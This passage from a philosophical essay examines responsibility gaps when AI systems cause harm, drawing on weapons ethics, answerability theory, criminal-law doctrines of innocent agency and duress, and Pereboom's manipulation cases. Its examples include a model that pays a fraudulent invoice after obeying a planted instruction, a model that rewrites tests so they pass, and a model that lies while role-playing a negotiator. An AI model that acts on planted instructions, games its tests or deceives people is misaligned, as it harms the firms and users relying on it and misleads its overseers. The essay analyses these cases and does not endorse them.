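- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a particular column of soldiers. She did not control whether it bombed that column, because in similar situations it might have chosen another target or none. But she did control a broader outcome, that the weapon went out and might bomb some target. The bombing of that column is one way that outcome could come about. Himmelreich argues that control over this broader outcome, which amounts to control over a risk, is enough to meet the control condition.

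Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who uses a machine that kills one of two people at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Himmelreich admits that the cases differ, since the killer has bad intentions and the commander may have good ones. Another difficulty is that control over the broader outcome seems to be little more than control over whether to deploy the weapon, which Sparrow never denied the commander had. This leaves open whether she deserves blame for deploying it.

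Himmelreich agrees that control does not settle whether someone is blameworthy. In another of his examples, the head of a mountain rescue team orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. She should explain her decision and perhaps apologise, but she is blameworthy only if she was negligent or reckless. So his argument shows that the commander is answerable for the risk she took, but whether she is culpable depends on what she knew and how reasonable the risk was.

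In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman comes closer to showing culpability. He discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others from his platoon, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her family. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. Schieman argues that the superiors who kept him on duty share the blame, and that their share does not reduce Green's. Similarly, a commander would be to blame for using a weapon that she had reason to believe could not distinguish soldiers from civilians.

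This reasoning depends on the warnings. If a soldier with a spotless record had committed the same crime, we would probably blame him and not his superiors. If a machine with an equally good record did it, the superiors would have the same defence, but there would be no soldier to blame. Sparrow's argument requires a case like this, and Schieman's example does not rule one out.

Recent work on warfare mostly restates the case for holding commanders responsible. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, discuss adapting accessory liability and command responsibility, the doctrine that holds superiors legally responsible for their subordinates' crimes. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (2024) finds the doctrine's theoretical basis sound but raises serious concerns about applying it in practice. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026)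 argues that commanders cannot give up their responsibilities. It warns that AI could become a "moral car wash", letting leaders see a killing as technically authorised rather than as something they did.

These arguments assume that the humans in charge have a real opportunity to intervene. In *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, Küsters and Conradie think that human oversight of military AI often exists in name only. They mention the use of military AI in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and blame the weak oversight on factors such as opaque systems, poor incentives and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily). If they are right, the person who approves a strike may have too little control to deserve much blame. But whoever designed the process knowing that the approval would mean nothing could be culpable instead.

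### Answerable without blame

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that we hold people responsible in enough different ways that at least one will apply to someone. Himmelreich, drawing on the philosopher David Shoemaker, describes some of these ways. We may judge somebody's character, resent them for showing too little regard for others, or ask them to justify what they did. An engineer who does not deserve resentment may still have to justify what she did.

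The more kinds of responsibility there are, the easier it is to find someone who has one of them, but a person who can be questioned about an AI system's misconduct may not be to blame for it. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the AI debate maps onto an older dispute about how important the "reactive attitudes" Strawson discussed, such as resentment, are to responsibility. People who think resentment is central to responsibility will not be satisfied with an explanation from an engineer who doesn't deserve to be resented.

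The most detailed argument of this kind, in Kiener's *AI and Responsibility*, concludes that there is too much responsibility. Kiener says that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harms of that type, even if they did nothing wrong. His main example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. We would think the driver callous if he said that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener says that the parents may demand an explanation and an assurance that the driver took care, even if they already know that he did.

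Kiener explains why with Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver had a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians, and now that he has hit one, answering for it is part of the next best thing he can do. Shoemaker thinks the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement the driver made.

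Kiener then applies his condition to AI. Carol designs software that speeds up a car when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the software accelerates, the tyres slip and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and so are any testers, regulators and others who contributed. Someone whose contribution was small may have a weaker duty to answer, but still has one. A person whose mistake played no part is not answerable. For example, Carol is not answerable if she writes a faulty backup system that would have caused a crash, but Dan's settings cause one first.

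It isn't feasible to make everyone answer, and picking out a few seems arbitrary. Kiener thinks this practical problem is the real difficulty about AI and responsibility.

His argument is about answerability, which he explicitly distinguishes from blameworthiness and from any duty to pay, so it does not show that Carol or Dan is culpable or liable. He anticipates the objection that blame is still missing, and replies that a gap exists only if blame is both needed and absent. He doubts that we would need blame if people reliably answered for the harm they caused, except where their answers revealed a fault. Someone who believes in gaps could accept all of this except the claim that we don't need blame, which concerns whether a gap would be bad. In the invoice case, Firm A and Firm B would owe the supplier an explanation even if both had been careful.

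### Many hands and group agents

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed gap is one of two familiar problems. If we think only of individuals, it is the problem of many hands. Otherwise, we can accept that groups such as companies may themselves be responsible.

If he is right that the responsibility gap is the problem of many hands, then AI has not created a new kind of gap. But the old kind could still leave nobody to blame.

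Group responsibility is more promising, because it offers a new candidate for blame. As Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain, the philosopher David Copp considers a case where every member of an organisation has an excuse or a justification for their part in a wrong. He finds it implausible that nobody is to blame, and concludes that the organisation itself must be a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that if an organisation cannot respond to moral reasons, it is exempt, however much we may want somebody to blame.

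That objection seems right, but there may be better grounds for blaming organisations. A company's procedures can lead it to make decisions that none of its members directly supports. If those procedures also allow it to recognise moral reasons and act on them, perhaps it can be culpable when no employee is. This would close some gaps, such as those where each department did its own job properly but the company never checked how their work fitted together. Other gaps would remain, because a company that as a whole took every reasonable precaution has the same excuse as a careful individual.

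### When the harm would be a crime

Sparrow's case for a gap relies heavily on comparing the machine with a human pilot, who would face a charge of war crimes. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this the "anthropomorphic mistake". They see no reason to decide how much blame is fitting for a machine's action by asking what a human would have deserved. If the machine is only a minimal agent, a young child is a better comparison, and we do not usually think something is missing when nobody blames a young child.

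Himmelreich includes the comparison with a human in his definition of a gap, but notes that the definition also seems to cover what animals do. Killing a hiker would be a serious crime if a person did it on purpose, but when a bear does it, we do not look for a culprit.

This shows that the comparison alone cannot prove that somebody ought to be blamed. But armies replace pilots with machines, not with bears or toddlers, and doing so removes someone who would have been culpable for a deliberate massacre. The people who remain may have been slightly careless, or not careless at all. Christian List, whom Veluwenkamp and Hindriks quote as an opponent, makes the related point that there is no guarantee that the responsibility of the humans involved will always match what we would have attributed to a human who did what the machine did.

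So there can be a partial gap even when somebody is culpable. An engineer who skipped a test deserves blame for skipping it and perhaps for the deaths that followed, but less than someone who killed the same people on purpose. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge in a note that gaps could be defined by degree in this way. The argument from fault or accident still works when the harm would be a crime, but the culprit's fault may be much smaller than the crime.

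The arguments from command and from indirect blame are stronger when somebody intended the crime or ignored clear warnings of it. An officer who sends out a weapon expecting it to kill prisoners is about as culpable as one who orders soldiers to do it. C, who planted the instruction in the invoice, is as much a thief as if C had tricked a clerk. Johnson, Tigard and Kiener can still say who should explain what happened, and Johnson can say who might have to pay, but they do not identify anyone who deserves punishment.

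If nobody intended or could have foreseen the crime, and every person and company involved took due care, none of the seven arguments shows that anyone is to blame. The critics then have to say that we should not expect to find someone to blame. Simpson and Müller say this about the weapon that kills one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, although a soldier who deliberately killed non-combatants at that rate would be a murderer.

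## Can a model be excused at all?

When we excuse someone for a wrong, we treat them as an agent we could have blamed. We can excuse a clerk whom a forger tricked into sending money to a thief, because we would have blamed him if he had done it knowingly. Nobody excuses a cash machine for accepting a forged card. So before we can say that a planted instruction excuses the model in the invoice case, we have to decide whether the model is more like the clerk or the cash machine.

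### Which plea fits a model?

Strawson's distinction between excuses and exemptions depends on the goodwill we expect from one another. An excuse shows that the injury was compatible with that goodwill, as when a man treads on your hand while trying to help you. When we exempt someone, we stop expecting goodwill from them and take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which we manage or train them. He says we can talk and even negotiate with someone we regard this way, but not reason with them.

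Somebody defending a model could offer either an excuse or an exemption. "It didn't know that the instruction came from an outsider" has the form of an excuse. So does "It had no alternative", which might apply to a programming task that nobody could complete honestly. "It's only a machine" has the form of an exemption, like "He's only a child".

The plea "It wasn't itself" might suit the model that lied while playing a ruthless negotiator. Strawson explains that we normally deal with a man under normal stresses, so we don't hold against him what he does only under abnormal ones. This presupposes that he has a character of his own to return to. But a model's usual polite manner also comes from training and instructions, so it isn't obvious that the polite assistant, rather than the ruthless negotiator, is the real model.

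A plea of ignorance also presupposes that the agent can show ill will or carelessness. It clears the clerk because it explains the payment without either. If a model can't show ill will or carelessness, there is nothing for the plea to rule out.

### Reasons to exempt models

One reason to exempt models is Sparrow's condition that we can hold responsible only what can suffer punishment. Another is that models may have no moral point of view of their own. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* argues that agents deserve blame only for acts they can own as commitments. A person who makes a promise understands what she has taken on, can recognise whether she has kept it, and can stand by it or disown it. By this standard, someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure does not deserve blame, because he has made no commitment.

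According to the paper, commitment also requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker. A thermometer that reads 22°C is "about" the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. The paper puts language models in the same category. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, then a sampling procedure picks one. The model might therefore pay an invoice on one run and refuse the same invoice on the next, without any settled point of view that endorses either choice.

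The point about randomness is weak, because an operator can set a model to produce the most probable word every time, and that would hardly give it commitments. A description of the mechanism can't settle whether a model has commitments either, since a description of individual brain cells would not include a person's commitments. The lack of a settled point of view is a better reason. A model may condemn fraud in one conversation and assist it in another. People are inconsistent too, but we can confront a person with what he did yesterday, and he will usually recognise it as his own.

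A further reason is that blame isn't bad for a model. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes Butlin and Viebahn on an account of assertion that requires speakers to be sensitive to losing credibility, and requires the loss to be bad for them. Users can rate a chatbot's answers poorly and a developer can use the ratings to adjust it, but Butlin and Viebahn say this isn't bad for the chatbot, because it has no interests.

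This shows that blame would not hurt a model, but not quite that a model could not deserve it. A dying man with nothing left to lose can still deserve blame for a cruel remark. But he is the kind of being that cares how others regard him, so the comparison fails if a model never cares about anything.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* concludes that responsibility stays with the human designers, deployers, users and institutions. But its argument supports only the claim that the model is not responsible, and the people may have excuses of their own.

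### Could an artificial agent deserve blame?

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. One holds that an AI system could be a moral agent if its functional organisation were complex enough. The other holds that current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness or the ability to act for reasons rather than merely in accordance with them.

The philosopher Christian List belongs to the more accommodating camp. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, proposes three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

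- moral agency, which is the capacity to judge what is right and wrong and to respond appropriately to those judgements;
- knowledge, or at least reasonable access to the information needed for such judgements;
- control over the choice between the available options.

List thinks some companies already meet these conditions. A company with a compliance department and an ethics committee can consider objections to its conduct, answer them and change course. He regards such a company as a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. If it can be responsible, he sees no reason in principle why an electronic system could not be. He also warns against blaming something merely to avoid a gap, since nobody should blame a hurricane just because no human caused the damage. In 2021 he thought existing AI systems did not yet qualify.

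These conditions help separate exemption from excuse. An agent without moral agency is exempt, while an agent that has it but, through no fault of its own, lacks knowledge or control on a particular occasion has an excuse. List's examples of agents without the necessary knowledge include brainwashed people and people trapped where they cannot get information. A model that reads invoices has only the information in front of it and can't phone the supplier unless Firm B gives it the means. So if a model did have moral agency, it might quite often have an excuse.

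In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) applies a similar test to free will. A system has it if we have good reason to explain its behaviour as that of an agent that pursues goals, has alternatives and controls its actions. A competent adult normally passes this test, while a sleepwalker does not. Some models arguably pass too, since it is often useful to explain their behaviour by the goals they pursue. But an agent can choose freely in this sense without being able to tell right from wrong, so free will alone would not make a model blameworthy.

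*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* objects that robots cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires, because they are products of engineering. List would reply that parents also shape their children, who still become separate agents. A developer seems to have more say over a model's values than parents have over a child's. But the more a developer controls what its model becomes, the easier it is to hold the developer responsible for the result. The objection is therefore of little use to anyone who wants to clear both the model and its developer of blame.

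To be a moral agent, a model must make moral judgements that govern what it does. Current models can discuss whether a payment would be fraudulent, and they refuse some requests on moral grounds, which looks like moral agency. But if a clerk could explain why fraud is wrong and would still pay any stranger who told him to in writing, we would doubt that he was a competent moral agent. We have similar grounds to doubt a model that does the same.

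The Gradient's essay imagines future military robots with "machine guilt". Such a robot would represent an action as wrong, along with how serious the wrong was, and revise its future judgements in response, but it need not feel anything. The essay argues that the robot could deserve blame because it could acknowledge its fault and tell its critics how it was changing. Disabling or destroying it to express condemnation could also deter others and teach them what not to do, though the essay grants that this may not strictly be punishment if it does not harm the robot.

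A typical language model does not have machine guilt, because criticism during a conversation does not change its weights. It may apologise to Firm B and then, in a new conversation, pay the next fraudulent invoice. The developer could use the complaint to retrain the model, but retraining works whether or not the model deserves blame, so it belongs to Strawson's objective attitude. The essay suggests that designers might build robots that revise their judgements as soon as someone points out an error, which would make punishment unnecessary.

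Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can confer in whatever combination is useful, without settling what an AI system really is. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for harm it has caused, because the owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court might similarly seize the funds of an AI agent whose owner had died. They acknowledge that an agent could escape such sanctions by copying itself under a new identity, so the law would have to make identities hard to replace.

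This could be a good way to get victims paid, but nobody thinks the ship deserves to lose its cargo. Leibo and colleagues would reject this objection because they deny that there is any deeper fact about personhood for the law to get wrong. But if culpability depends on desert, they have shown how an AI agent could be liable, not how it could be culpable.

List's policy proposal has a similar limit. He would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that agreements to transfer responsibility plausibly fill gaps only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible.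 That seems right about culpability, because a firm can agree to pay for somebody else's wrong, but signing a contract cannot make it guilty.

### Promises without a promiser

Löhr argues that chatbots create a responsibility gap of their own. Someone who asserts or promises something takes on a commitment to the listener, who can complain if the assertion is false or the speaker breaks the promise. Chatbots produce what seem to be assertions and promises, and we have no other words for them. If a chatbot cannot take on a commitment and no human made one, the listener has nobody to hold to what the chatbot said.

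One answer is that the chatbot speaks for the company. Löhr accepts this for simple purchases, so if someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But he also imagines an "Alexa 2.0" that slowly learns its owner's habits. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon had warned that the device would make mistakes while it learned, and its technicians find no defect. Löhr thinks Amazon is not responsible in this case. He concludes that we must either deny that such chatbots really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do, or extend our notion of responsibility to them, which he prefers.

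Denying that chatbots really promise seems less mysterious than Löhr suggests. An actor who says "I promise" on stage has promised nothing, and we can easily describe what she did. We can also assess the company's conduct. If it sells a device that says "I promise" to people who will rely on it, knowing it will often fail, the company may be to blame for misleading them. Löhr's example also depends on a device that learns in use, as Matthias's lift did.

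Suppose the model in the invoice case had emailed the supplier to promise payment by Friday. Firm B would owe the money anyway, and the supplier would know where to complain. The supplier could not get a sincere apology from whoever made the promise, but that gap is small compared with losing the money.

### Four ways to classify the model

Each of the following views of the model has different implications for the people in the invoice case.

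| The model is | Comparison | What C did | What matters for Firms A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | A cash machine that accepts a forged card | Used a tool to steal | Whether A made it safe enough to sell and B used it carefully |
| An exempt agent | A small child sent to pay a bill | Took advantage of an agent that could not know better | Whether they gave it a task it was unfit for, or left it unsupervised |
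| An excused agent | A competent clerk whom a forger deceived | Deceived a normally responsible agent | Whether they could reasonably have prevented the deception |
| A blameworthy agent | A clerk who ignored obvious signs of fraud | Deceived an agent that should have refused | Whether they trained or supervised it badly, and so share the blame |

C is culpable on every view, and each firm has to answer for its own care. But the classification affects how much care is enough. Firm B could reasonably leave a competent clerk alone with the invoices, but not a child. So if Firm B says its model is exempt, it raises the standard of care it has to meet.

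The classification matters even more when there is no C. Suppose the payment went astray because someone at Firm B worded an instruction badly in good faith, and both firms had taken reasonable care. This looks like an equipment failure if the model is a tool, but if the model is blameworthy, there is a culprit and therefore no gap.

Excusing a model leaves no responsibility gap. A genuine excuse would also clear a person in the same position, so no blame is missing. But if the model is exempt, meaning that it cannot deserve blame at all, a person in its position might have deserved blame. Matthias and Sparrow see a gap in this case, while their critics do not.

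When someone says that a model's context excuses its misconduct, we should ask whether the same context would have excused a human clerk. If so, there is no responsibility gap, but if not, the speaker has exempted the model rather than excused it. The invoice case looks more like exemption, since a clerk who took payment instructions from a stranger would probably deserve some blame.

Exemption also seems the best description of current models in general. They do too much on their own for the comparison with a cash machine to be very helpful. If we excused models that misbehave under manipulation, we would have to be ready to blame those that misbehave without it. But the reasons for exempting models apply equally to both. List's argument suggests that this could change if future models had better moral judgement and reliably acted on it.

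### The conversation and the trained model

Even if a model is exempt, the idea that its context excuses it is partly right. A thermometer that reads 40°C because somebody held a lighter under it is working properly, but one that reads 40°C in a cool room is defective. We can similarly ask whether misconduct came from the conversation or from the model.

Context-driven misconduct usually results from both the model's disposition and its context. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and a thing can have it even when those conditions are absent, just as a glass sitting in a cupboard is still fragile. Before C's invoice arrived, the model was already disposed to follow instructions it found in documents. Training had either produced that disposition or failed to remove it, and C's text triggered it.

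A chatbot's personality depends on the particular model as well as the context, as a footnote in Leibo and colleagues illustrates. Some people spend months building up a companion chatbot's personality through long conversations. When the company releases a new model, the same record of conversations sometimes produces very different behaviour.

This suggests comparing the model with other well-made models. When a man wounds a stranger because someone has threatened his family, we usually infer nothing bad about his character, because many decent people would have given in. Similarly, if the other models would also have obeyed C's instruction, we learn little about this one in particular. But if most of them would have ignored it, this model has a weakness the others lack, however cunning C was.

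We can also tolerate excusing people partly because the pressures that excuse them are rare. Suppose one invoice in 100,000 contains a planted instruction. A clerk who handles 10,000 invoices a year will probably not see one in a given year. If copies of a single model, all with the same disposition, handle 100 million invoices a year, they will meet such instructions routinely, about 1,000 times a year.

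A clerk who has been fooled once is likely to be more careful next time, but a model that keeps no notes begins its next conversation as if nothing had happened. Firm B can delete the conversation in which the fraud occurred, but the disposition remains in the weights.

The disposition may not be a defect that the developer could simply remove. Firm B wanted a model that follows written instructions, but this one could not reliably tell whose instructions to follow. Similarly, a company may want a model that can play a tough negotiator but does not lie to customers. The programmer, however, had no use for the tendency to rewrite tests so that they pass.

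C's deception cannot excuse the model's disposition, because the model had that disposition before C deceived it. Someone might plead instead that the model did not choose its training. This plea resembles Strawson's case of people who were "peculiarly unfortunate in [their] formative circumstances", whom we tend to regard with the objective attitude. It therefore has the form of an exemption, whereas the plea that C deceived the model has the form of an excuse. The excuse directs our attention to C, who wrote the instruction, while the exemption directs it to Firm A, whose culpability depends on what it knew and what it could have done.

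## When a human wrongdoer is excused, who takes the blame?

Criminal courts have long had to decide who is to blame when the person who carried out a crime is excused, because criminals often get other people to act for them by deceiving them, threatening them or choosing people too young to know better. Judges have mostly looked at what each remaining person did, knew and intended. They have mostly not assumed that the excused person's share of the blame must go to somebody else, or that it disappears. We might be drawn to either assumption if the model in the invoice case is not to blame, and conclude that its share must go to somebody such as C or Firm A, or that nobody bears it.

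### Acting through an innocent person

*Participating in Crime* (2007), a Law Commission report on reforming the law of England and Wales, gives an example of the doctrine of innocent agency. D asks P to deliver a parcel to V. P does not know that the parcel contains a bomb, which kills V. P has committed no crime, but D is guilty of murder, just as if D had delivered the parcel in person.

Section 2.06(2)(a) of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), which influenced the criminal codes of more than thirty American states, contains a version of the doctrine. D is accountable for P's conduct if D causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to act, and does so with "the kind of culpability that is sufficient for the commission of the offense". The second condition concerns D's state of mind, so D would be as innocent as P if D had honestly believed that the parcel contained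 a book.

Under a Kentucky statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Liability for conduct of innocent or irresponsible person*, someone who deliberately uses another person to commit a crime is liable whether that person lacks legal capacity (an exemption) or doesn't know what they are taking part in (an excuse).

Courts needed a doctrine like this because an accomplice helps with or encourages somebody else's crime, so if P has committed no crime, there seems to be nothing for D to be an accomplice to. D could hand a loaded gun to a nine-year-old who wants to hurt V, or threaten to cut off the fingers of P's child unless P steals something, and escape conviction for the wounding or the theft. English judges found ways to avoid these results. The Law Commission quotes the legal scholar Andrew Ashworth, who says that D, "considered in isolation", is surely no less culpable than if P had been guilty.

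In *Regina v Cogan and Another* (1975), Leak persuaded Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. The court cleared Cogan because it accepted that he really believed she consented, even if unreasonably, but it upheld Leak's conviction. A careless belief can still deserve blame, so Cogan's acquittal doesn't show that he had a good moral excuse. Leak would have been just as guilty whether or not Cogan had one.

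Sometimes nobody is guilty. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a father gives his six-year-old son money for a carton of milk, and the boy takes the milk without paying. An adult who did this would be guilty of theft, but the boy is too young to be guilty, and the father is not guilty either, because he was not dishonest. This is a very small responsibility gap, and it arises without AI. Few people would feel that justice required a culprit, which gives some support to the critics who think we can live with such gaps.

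### Threats

In *R v Bourne* (1952), a man had terrorised his wife into a sexual act with a dog, and a jury convicted him of aiding and abetting the offence. He argued on appeal that he could not have abetted a crime if his wife could not be convicted of it. The court rejected this argument and, according to LawTeacher's case summary, *R v Bourne* (2019), held that duress would have excused her from punishment but would not have meant that there was no offence.

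The Law Commission wanted to exclude people who act under duress from the doctrine of innocent agency. A parent who steals to save a child's fingers knows they are stealing, so they are not "wholly innocent", unlike the person carrying the parcel. Under this proposal, the person who made the threat is still guilty of theft, but as an accomplice instead of as the main offender.

The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen opposed any defence of duress. A 1971 Court of Appeal judgment published by BAILII quotes his fear that criminals might "confer impunity upon their agents" by threatening them, but holds that duress is a defence to perjury and almost every other crime. Stephen was right that a threat can excuse the person who receives it, but it does not excuse the person who makes it.

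In English law duress is no defence to murder. If a gunman forces a bystander to kill someone, a court can convict both of murder, and neither conviction makes the other less serious. If this is too harsh on the bystander, it is because the bystander had no fair chance to refuse, not because the gunman's guilt reduces the bystander's.

### A drugged intention

Other kinds of pressure change what a person wants. In 1992 a jury convicted Barry Kingston of indecently assaulting a fifteen-year-old boy. Tan (1994), in *Law Report*, explains that Kingston's co-defendant, Penn, had drugged the boy and set up the encounter to blackmail Kingston. Kingston argued in his defence that Penn had secretly drugged him too, and that without the drug he would have controlled his desires.

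The trial judge told the jury that "a drugged intent is still an intent", so they could convict Kingston without deciding whether Penn had drugged him. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. According to the European Commission of Human Rights' *Kingston v. the United Kingdom* (1997), it reasoned that if a secretly given drug had made him form an intention he would not otherwise have formed, "the operative fault was not his". In 1994 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, unanimously disagreed. Lord Mustill said that the mental element of a crime concerns whether the defendant intended the act, not whether he was morally to blame for intending it. A judge could consider the drug when sentencing.

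If Kingston's story was true, Penn wronged him by drugging him, but both men were still guilty of the assault. Penn had admitted the assault, and the jury convicted him of drugging the boy.

The case is more informative about liability than about culpability. Tan reports that Lord Mustill saw an "instinctive attraction" in the view that the law should not punish someone for the results of an event outside his control. He rejected the defence partly on the practical ground that false claims would be easy to make and hard to test. Crown Prosecution Service guidance still applies his ruling to defendants who say somebody spiked their drink.

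By contrast, defendants in Australia are not responsible under the federal criminal code for conduct that results from intoxication they did not bring on themselves, even if the prosecution proves intent, according to the Attorney-General's Department's guide *8.5 Involuntary intoxication*. The American Law Institute's code is stricter and excuses them only if they lacked substantial capacity to see that the act was wrong or to obey the law.

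The Australian guide describes a young man named Walsh, who drank from a glass that may have contained a hallucinogenic drug and later stabbed a woman many times at a neighbour's house. In 1984 a Queensland court acquitted him of attempted murder and of lesser offences. Suppose one of his friends had drugged the glass as a prank. The friend would deserve blame for a reckless and nasty trick, but hardly for attempted murder, because he never imagined that anyone would get stabbed. Walsh's acquittal could not make the friend guilty of the stabbing.

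The person in the background can also be more to blame than the person who acts. Suppose D gives P a gun that D knows is loaded with real bullets, but tells P it holds blanks. P, who knows that V has a weak heart, fires at V to frighten him and kills him. According to the Law Commission, P is guilty of manslaughter and D of murder, because P meant only to frighten V, while D meant V to die.

### Children and commanders

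Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, covers anyone who commits a crime through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible" (quoted in the University of Nottingham's *Commission through another person*). A digest by the Case Matrix Network describes such an offender as someone who controls the will of those who physically carry out the crime, and says the drafters meant to include people who use a criminally responsible person as their instrument. A general who has prisoners shot can therefore be fully guilty along with the officers who shoot them.

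In its first conviction, in 2012, the court found Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, guilty of conscripting and enlisting children under fifteen and using them in fighting. It sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The court could not have tried the children for anything they did, because it has no jurisdiction over anyone who was under eighteen at the time of an alleged crime. The judges convicted Lubanga for recruiting and using the children, not for the children's own acts, and recruiting a child is a crime even if the child never fights.

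Sparrow used child soldiers to argue that a commander may not control what a blameless subordinate chooses to do. The case against Lubanga did not require that kind of control, because he plainly controlled whether he recruited children. But as Sparrow could correctly reply, recruiting a child is a different wrong from killing a particular villager, and a conviction for the first does not establish who, if anyone, is to blame for the second.

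Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted Dominic Ongwen when he was about nine years old, and he rose to command a brigade. In 2021 the International Criminal Court convicted him of 61 crimes, including murder, torture and enslavement, which he had committed as an adult. The judges rejected his plea of duress because they found that he had not been under threat of imminent death or serious injury when he committed the crimes. He was a senior commander who sometimes ignored Kony's orders, and he had had chances to leave.

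The judges took Ongwen's abduction into account when they sentenced him to 25 years rather than life. Kony and his men gravely wronged Ongwen and helped make him someone who would do terrible things to others. We can blame them for that and still blame Ongwen for his own crimes.

### Plum and the neuroscientists

Some philosophers would go further than Ongwen's lawyers and say that nobody deserves blame for acts if something outside their control made them do it. Derk Pereboom argues for this in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) with four stories about a man called Plum, who kills a woman called White for his own advantage. In each story, Plum acts on desires that he endorses, is not out of his mind, and would have listened to some reasons against killing her. The stories differ in what causes his reasoning.

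1. Neuroscientists created Plum and directly control his thoughts by something like radio.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they do not control him afterwards.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum grew up normally, in a world where past events and the laws of nature determine everything that people do.

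Pereboom says Plum is not to blame in the first case. He then argues that none of the differences between one case and the next could make Plum blameworthy, because factors beyond his control determine what he does in every case. It follows that Plum is not to blame in the fourth case, and that if our own world is like that case, nobody deserves blame for anything.

If a model is excused because its training determined its behaviour, and determinism is true, then the engineers who trained it would deserve no blame either, because earlier causes determined what they did. Pereboom accepts this kind of conclusion. He thinks that we may still restrain dangerous people and urge wrongdoers to change, but not because they deserve to suffer. On his view, every wrong would leave a gap in culpability, whether or not it involved AI.

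Michael McKenna replies by taking the cases in reverse order. In the fourth case, Plum is an ordinary man who kills for gain, and it is at least not obvious that he is blameless. If the cases really are alike, it isn't obvious that he is blameless in the first case either. That is hard to believe, because in the first case other people are controlling his thoughts from moment to moment. It is easier to believe about the third case, since plenty of people with bad upbringings seem to deserve blame for what they do as adults, as Ongwen's judges evidently thought he did.

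If McKenna is right, Plum and the people who manipulated him may all be blameworthy. Harry Frankfurt had already allowed for this in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He imagined a drug addict who is happy to be addicted, and whose addiction someone else deliberately caused. Frankfurt said that both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, although neither is solely responsible.

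If the neuroscientists wanted White dead, they are to blame for her death on any ordinary view of blame, whether or not Plum is. Pereboom also considers a version in which the manipulation comes from a machine that formed by accident, with no designer. He thinks Plum is still not to blame, and in this version there is nobody else to blame.

### A fire with three possible causes

A man fleeing a fire in a crowded theatre panics and shoves an old woman out of his way. She falls and breaks her hip. Most of us would excuse him, or at least blame him much less than a man who shoved her to get a better seat.

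If an arsonist started the fire to hurt the audience, the arsonist is to blame for the woman's injury as well as the fire. If the theatre's owner caused the fire by piling old costumes against a heater, he may be to blame, depending on what he knew or should have known. If lightning started the fire, and the building had good exits and working alarms, nobody is to blame.

The Law Commission gives the example of a man who forgets that he has left a loaded shotgun on the kitchen table. His seven-year-old son picks it up and accidentally kills the postman. The Commission says that the father did not use his son as an innocent agent, because he never intended the boy to do anything. A court would instead ask whether leaving the gun there was grossly negligent and whether it was a close enough cause of the death. If both are true, the father is guilty of manslaughter.

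The American Law Institute's code distinguishes two kinds of carelessness. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person should have noticed such a risk but didn't. In both cases the conduct must fall far below what we could expect of a law-abiding or reasonable person in the same situation. An owner who knew about the costumes and the heater and did nothing was probably reckless. If a cleaner had moved them there an hour before, the owner may not even have been negligent.

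The man who shoved the woman has an equally good excuse however the fire began, because he was just as frightened and had just as little time to think. This is a strong reason to deny that an excuse works by passing blame on to someone else. If it did, his excuse should fail when lightning started the fire, because there would be nobody else to blame. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman uses the term "pie fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to divide among those responsible.

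*Duress of circumstances?* (2005) reports that *R v Hasan*, a House of Lords case, distinguishes human threats, which can support a defence of duress, from threats arising from circumstances, which fall under the separate defence of necessity. The American Law Institute's section on duress is likewise limited to unlawful force. One possible reason for treating human threats differently is that they leave somebody else to prosecute. That might be a sensible basis for deciding whom to punish, but it is hard to see why a man who acted in a panic during a fire would deserve more blame if lightning had started it than if an arsonist had.

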